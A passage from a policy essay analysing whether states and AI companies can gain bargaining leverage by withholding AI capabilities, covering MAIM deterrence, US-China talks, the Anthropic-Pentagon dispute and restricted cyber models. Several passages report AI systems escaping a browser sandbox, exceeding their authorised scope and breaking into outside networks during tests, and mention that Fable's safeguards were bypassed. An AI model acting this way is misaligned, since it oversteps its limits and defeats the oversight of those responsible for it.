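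*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks that escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or the chip supply chain. The threat alone might be enough to make governments restrain their own projects. For this to be stable, each side must be able to see what the other is doing and sabotage it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the theory partly as a prediction that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. The nuclear record gives this some support, because governments have repeatedly considered attacking rivals' nuclear plants. But they decided against several of those attacks, and sabotage did not always slow the target. Iran, for example, began enriching uranium to 60 percent after the 2021 explosion at Natanz.

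Critics doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's AI work to intervene in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises this objection in its title. In the breakout example, a government with 145 days might notice a large run, argue about what it meant and act, but with 16 days it might not learn of the run until it had finished. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a related assumption, that outsiders can both monitor and interrupt some level of progress, and that interrupting it would prevent the development of AI smarter than humans. Wildeford is sceptical of the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

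*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a well-funded project might become so resistant to cyberattacks and secret sabotage that its rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A threat to bomb a data centre in the United States or China is also less credible than a threat to bomb one in a country without nuclear weapons. A speaker in an 80,000 Hours discussion of AI and nuclear deterrence notes that although the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, the United States cannot push Russia too far on matters Russia cares about enough. The same limit would apply to threats made with an advanced AI system, unless the system could disable the other side's nuclear forces.

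*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) evaluates MAIM as an analogue of nuclear deterrence. The virtual nuclear arsenals in Mazarr's earlier work were supposed to deter by surviving an attack, whereas MAIM works only if the AI projects are vulnerable to one.

This weakens the bargaining position of a state that hopes to win concessions by holding back. In Spaniel's model, a state gets nothing if its rival can credibly threaten to destroy its programme, so a rival that can rely on sabotage has no need to make concessions. If sabotage is unreliable, the state has leverage, but the stability that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope for disappears. A state might still win some concessions if sabotage would probably work but the rival would rather not risk a war to find out. The most natural concession would then be restraint in return, which two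 states with similar projects could offer each other more easily than money or territory.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments that could make such an exchange, held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which are nearly identical, though the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers.

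The channel is for warnings about accidents and attacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on when to notify each other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

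Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The next round of the dialogue was scheduled for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

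None of this limits what either country can build. A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions concerns how an army uses a system, and a rival could hardly verify it from outside. The incident channel might eventually help a little, because agreeing on which incidents were serious enough to report would give the two governments some practice in defining a dangerous capability together.

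For now neither government is offering restraint. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and Trump opposes international rules that might hold the technology back. This leaves little to bargain with, as Fuhrmann's theory would predict, because a rival has no reason to make concessions if it expects a state to build the most capable systems anyway.

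Restraint would also weaken an AI leader's position more than it has weakened Japan's. Other countries already had bombs, and Japan has stayed months or years from one for half a century without much harm to its position. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American government that wanted to bargain with a pause would have to get something in return quickly, preferably a Chinese pause. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said that China remained close enough to believe it could catch up, which makes talks on cooperation harder. That closeness also gives China a reason to refuse a deal that would fix the American lead in place.

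### Could a middle power extract anything?

Ward-Jackson and McBride write about countries well behind those two. They cite an estimate that a fully independent European digital industry would take $300 billion and a decade. They would settle for the ability to build a "good enough" model quickly if Europe suddenly lost access to the best foreign ones.

They want a coalition of willing countries, each with a national laboratory, a strong AI company or something similar. The members would learn to adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download, share data and computing power, and train specialists. Their governments would practise switching suppliers. Singapore's SEA-LION programme, which builds on Meta's LLaMA and the Chinese model Qwen, is their example of a country doing useful work behind the frontier. The members would also have to agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such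 as a sudden export ban.

This is sensible insurance, but it reproduces only part of how nuclear latency works. Japan's capability worries other governments because a Japanese bomb would change the balance of power in Asia. A European model somewhat weaker than the leading American and Chinese ones would worry hardly anyone, so nobody would make concessions to prevent it. Ward-Jackson and McBride do claim that AI latency would deter, but it would do so by making a cut-off less damaging to Europe and so less tempting to threaten. Europe might be better able to resist American or Chinese pressure but still be unable to demand much itself.

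To bargain through fear, a middle power would have to be close to something more dangerous. The hardware for a training run on the scale of Grok 4 is within reach. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, the 40,000 chips needed to finish the run in a year would cost around $1.2 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. But a copy of a 2025 model would add little to the danger from existing systems. The best chips also come mainly from American companies, and Washington could refuse to license the sale if it suspected the buyer wanted to use them as a threat. The middle power would be in much the same position as South Korea in 1975.

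Its position would improve if the United States and China stopped first. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, the next closest country would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years after the two stopped. Its chips would then threaten the arrangement, and the two powers would have a reason to reward it for joining. The draft treaty suggests benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions for countries that refuse. West Germany had a similar opportunity in the 1960s, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty's sponsors needed its signature.

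The holdout would still have to bargain with two great powers that agreed with each other, which West Germany never quite had to do. The treaty would let members disrupt a dangerous project by force if other measures failed, and a country without nuclear weapons could do less to deter them. The holdout could probably get computing power, technical help or a say in the rules, but larger demands would make sanctions or an attack look more attractive.

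A few middle powers have a better option in the supply chain. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines that manufacturers need to make the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. The draft treaty leaves room on its governing council for states with "specific leverage over AI development". These countries can ask for something in return for continuing to supply the industry or helping to restrict it, without threatening to train a dangerous system.

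## Could an AI company gain concessions from a capability it holds back?

A company with a leading AI model could ask for something in return for supplying it, as the Netherlands could with its lithography machines. It could also act more like a latent state and ask for something in return for keeping a dangerous model to itself. Either bargain depends on five premises:

- The company has a capability that others want or fear.
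- It could credibly release the capability, or credibly hold it back.
- It can promise to keep its side of the bargain after the other party has paid.
- The other party has something to give, such as money, contracts, lighter regulation or a matching promise.
- The other party cannot get the capability more cheaply by compelling the company, building its own or buying from a competitor.

The last premise is harder for a company to meet than for a state, because the company has to obey laws made by the government it bargains with.

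### Threats, offers and privileges

A threat to release a dangerous model would be the closest parallel to a latent state's threat to build a bomb. But it would be hard to believe, because criminals could use the model against the company's own customers, the company could expect lawsuits and perhaps prosecution, and it would lose its leverage once it published the weights. There is no sign that any company tried this in 2026.

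A company could instead offer to withhold a model, for example by delaying it if competitors delay theirs. This offer is easier to believe, but competitors may suspect that the company is still working on the model or would have delayed it anyway.

In the most ordinary of these bargains, the company sells access to the model to some organisations and withholds it from others. Buyers can be paying partly for exclusivity, because a bank that can search its software for flaws before criminals can is safer than one that gets the tool on the same day as everyone else. A government that wants access might offer the company better treatment as well as money.

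### The Pentagon and the terms of use

The US defence department has used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, since 2024. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two then fell out over the terms of use. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened, mostly from undisputed facts.

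In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from defence work. Or the department might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

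Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and accused it of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department. Anthropic had set conditions, and the department already relied on Claude in sensitive systems, but the government made the explicit threats in this dispute. Anthropic did not ask for money or a change in the law in return for lifting its conditions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A company trying to exploit a customer's dependence would have made switching harder.

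Anthropic also had less to withhold than Trump's accusation implies. Once Claude was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not see how officials used it and had no technical way to enforce its terms. It could still hold back later versions, and by the end of April the Pentagon was no longer receiving the latest updates, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The premise about substitutes failed most clearly. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and OpenAI and Google both agreed to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes" in classified work. By 10 September, the Pentagon had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic (Constantin, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026). It expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic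 by October*, 2026).

OpenAI and Google claim that their agreements respect the same two limits. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the department could accept limits of this kind, and the dispute was partly about who had final authority. Hegseth had said that the other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

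### What the courts allowed

Courts have disagreed about how far the government may go against such a supplier. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the blacklisting, ruling that it violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She called it retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism but accepted that the department could choose another vendor.

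A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion of Anthropic from defence contracts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two rulings rest on different laws. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the appeals case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of what the company said in public.

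According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the court's majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. This resembles Volpe's threat-assurance trade-off. Because Anthropic trains Claude, it can limit what Claude does, but a customer may also doubt any promise that Claude will follow instructions.

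On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse thought a rehearing was likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

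Anthropic claims the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, yet it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government can do only limited damage by refusing to buy from a company with so many other customers.

### Did Mythos improve Anthropic's position?

In April 2026, while its lawsuits against the department were under way, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. It had never before published a model card, the technical description of a model, without putting the model on sale (*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*). Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* reports that it found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's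 makers.

Anthropic granted eleven launch partners access to the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The launch partners were to use it for defensive security work. Anthropic set a price of $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens, but promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It asked no government for anything in its announcement.

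The White House soon began looking for a way around its own ban. Amodei met officials on 17 April, when the administration wanted wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Axios reported that by the end of the month the National Security Agency was using the model, other agencies were "clamoring" for it, and officials were drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply chain designation. One source described the effort as a way to "save face and bring em back in".

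This is the best evidence from 2026 that a restricted model can strengthen a company's bargaining position. It supports the first premise, since the government wanted Mythos badly enough to reconsider a policy it had announced two months earlier. But it does not show that Anthropic made access conditional on anything. Anthropic was already trying to keep its government business, so it had good reason to supply agencies that asked.

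The gains were also limited. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (1 May 2026) reported that no guidance was final and that Hegseth had just told Congress that "an ideological lunatic" ran the company. The Pentagon continued to remove Claude.

The administration also opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120 (The Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, 2026). Its reasons were security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing new users with the government. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more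 partners*.

### An order to switch the models off

By June, Anthropic had two models of this class. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked dangerous uses, while Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for everyone that day.

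The government seemed worried about a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and said the method had turned up only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

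The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Noqta, a technology site, Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, work on standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic might have done much of this anyway, but in this exchange the government withheld access and the company made the promises.

The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. A restricted release is not always the company's own idea, which is another reason not to assume the company is using it to bargain.

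A government can stop a company from selling a model more easily than it can compel the company to supply one. Hegseth chose to exclude Claude's developer rather than compel it under the Defense Production Act. The Act might have got him the existing Claude on his own terms, but the next version would still have depended on engineers who could resign.

### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI also held back some of a model's capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release the model with safeguards, but to give its advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

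OpenAI had specific safety reasons for this. In one test, Astra broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another, it found and used two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, and says that tighter security has brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A model kept from the public can still affect outside systems. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu notes that in 2026 systems under test reached outside networks, among them OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face and a Meta model that hacked a third party.

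OpenAI may have had a commercial motive as well as a safety one. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and restricting the best functions to approved customers could make them easier to sell at a premium. OpenAI demanded nothing from governments or competitors in its announcement, and there is no evidence that any of them gave it anything in return.

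Later in September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Again, OpenAI is not known to have demanded or received anything in return for holding the model back. Such a model would be a poor bargaining chip, because a company cannot credibly promise to restrain a system it does not fully control.

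### Promises between companies

Companies could also trade restraint with one another. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its revised policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This condition does not offer competitors a trade, because they could obtain a pause only by falling behind, not by promising to pause too. Anthropic neither demanded nor received anything in return. The simplest explanation is that it did not want to stop while others carried on.

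Amodei came closer to an exchange in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

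OpenAI granted part of what Amodei asked for. But Anthropic had not made its own commitment depend on OpenAI's, so Altman was following an example rather than giving something in exchange for Anthropic's commitment. The pledges on evaluators also do not slow any company down. An agreement to slow down would be harder to reach, because each company would have to trust the others to keep to it, and competition law might prohibit one.

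On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. According to Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The companies made promises to the government, but there is no sign that the government promised them anything.

The companies could still benefit if the accord replaced binding law. OpenAI's later conduct does not fit that motive well, because it told California's governor on 20 October that it supported mandatory annual audits, according to Broadband Breakfast.

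### How long does a lead last?

A company can charge for access to a capability only while others lack it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading ones.

Suppose that access to a restricted model is worth *v* a month to a government, and that a good enough substitute will arrive in *m* months. Negotiations take *t* months, and compelling the company would cost the government *s*. The most it should pay is the smaller of

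v × (m − t) and s

If *v* is $30 million and *m* is 4, access is worth $120 million at the start. After three months of talks, which is how long Amodei and a Pentagon official spent exchanging emails and draft terms, it is worth $30 million. If the government could compel the company at a cost of $20 million in legal fees and delay, it should never pay more than $20 million for access.

Prices have fallen, as this would suggest. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April. Cheaper computing may explain some or all of the fall.

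Anthropic's own models have also eroded the advantage. Without its safeguards, the general-purpose Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 percent on a cybersecurity test where the restricted Mythos 5.1 had scored 61.7 percent. It also outscored Mythos 5.1 on a second cybersecurity test and a protein design test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5.2 has safeguards. Anthropic therefore mainly restricts use of the model without those safeguards.

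Open-weight models also weaken a company's offer to withhold a capability. Once anyone can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards, it makes little sense to grant Anthropic or OpenAI concessions for withholding theirs.

Competitors that lag by four months on average may lag by more in a specialised skill such as finding software flaws. A company that stays four months ahead also always has something newer to restrict. But it has to keep developing at full speed to stay ahead, so it would lose this leverage if it kept a promise to slow down while its competitors continued.

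### Marketing, or a bid for favourable rules?

Some critics think calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to sell it. Others suspect AI companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that would burden their competitors. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025.

The programmer Simon Willison, on the other hand, thought that restricting Mythos to security researchers sounded necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, 2026). Outsiders can check part of the companies' case, because the people who maintain a piece of software can tell whether the flaws a model reports in it are real. But confirming the flaws does not show whether the company would have restricted the model if doing so had hurt its business.

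In April Anthropic presented Mythos as exceptionally capable, but in June, when the government intervened, the company stressed that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. The two claims are compatible, although a sceptic could say that Anthropic emphasises the danger when it sells exclusive access and plays it down when regulators act. In April it was describing what Mythos could do without the safeguards it later built for Fable, and in June a few minor flaws that someone had found by getting past those safeguards.

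The suspicion about favourable rules is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic openly wants regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposes that developers of the most capable models publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them.

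Lawfare points out that these duties would fall on Anthropic itself and that Amodei wants to spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. A critic can answer that Anthropic already does some of this work, so the rules would burden it less than they would a newcomer about to cross the threshold.

Anthropic also believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Such a power would probably affect open-weight developers most, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. They are also the competitors that can release a model as capable as a restricted one within months. Anthropic could therefore profit from some of the rules it recommends, even if it recommends them sincerely. So far it has gained little from asking, since model testing under the 2 June executive order is voluntary.
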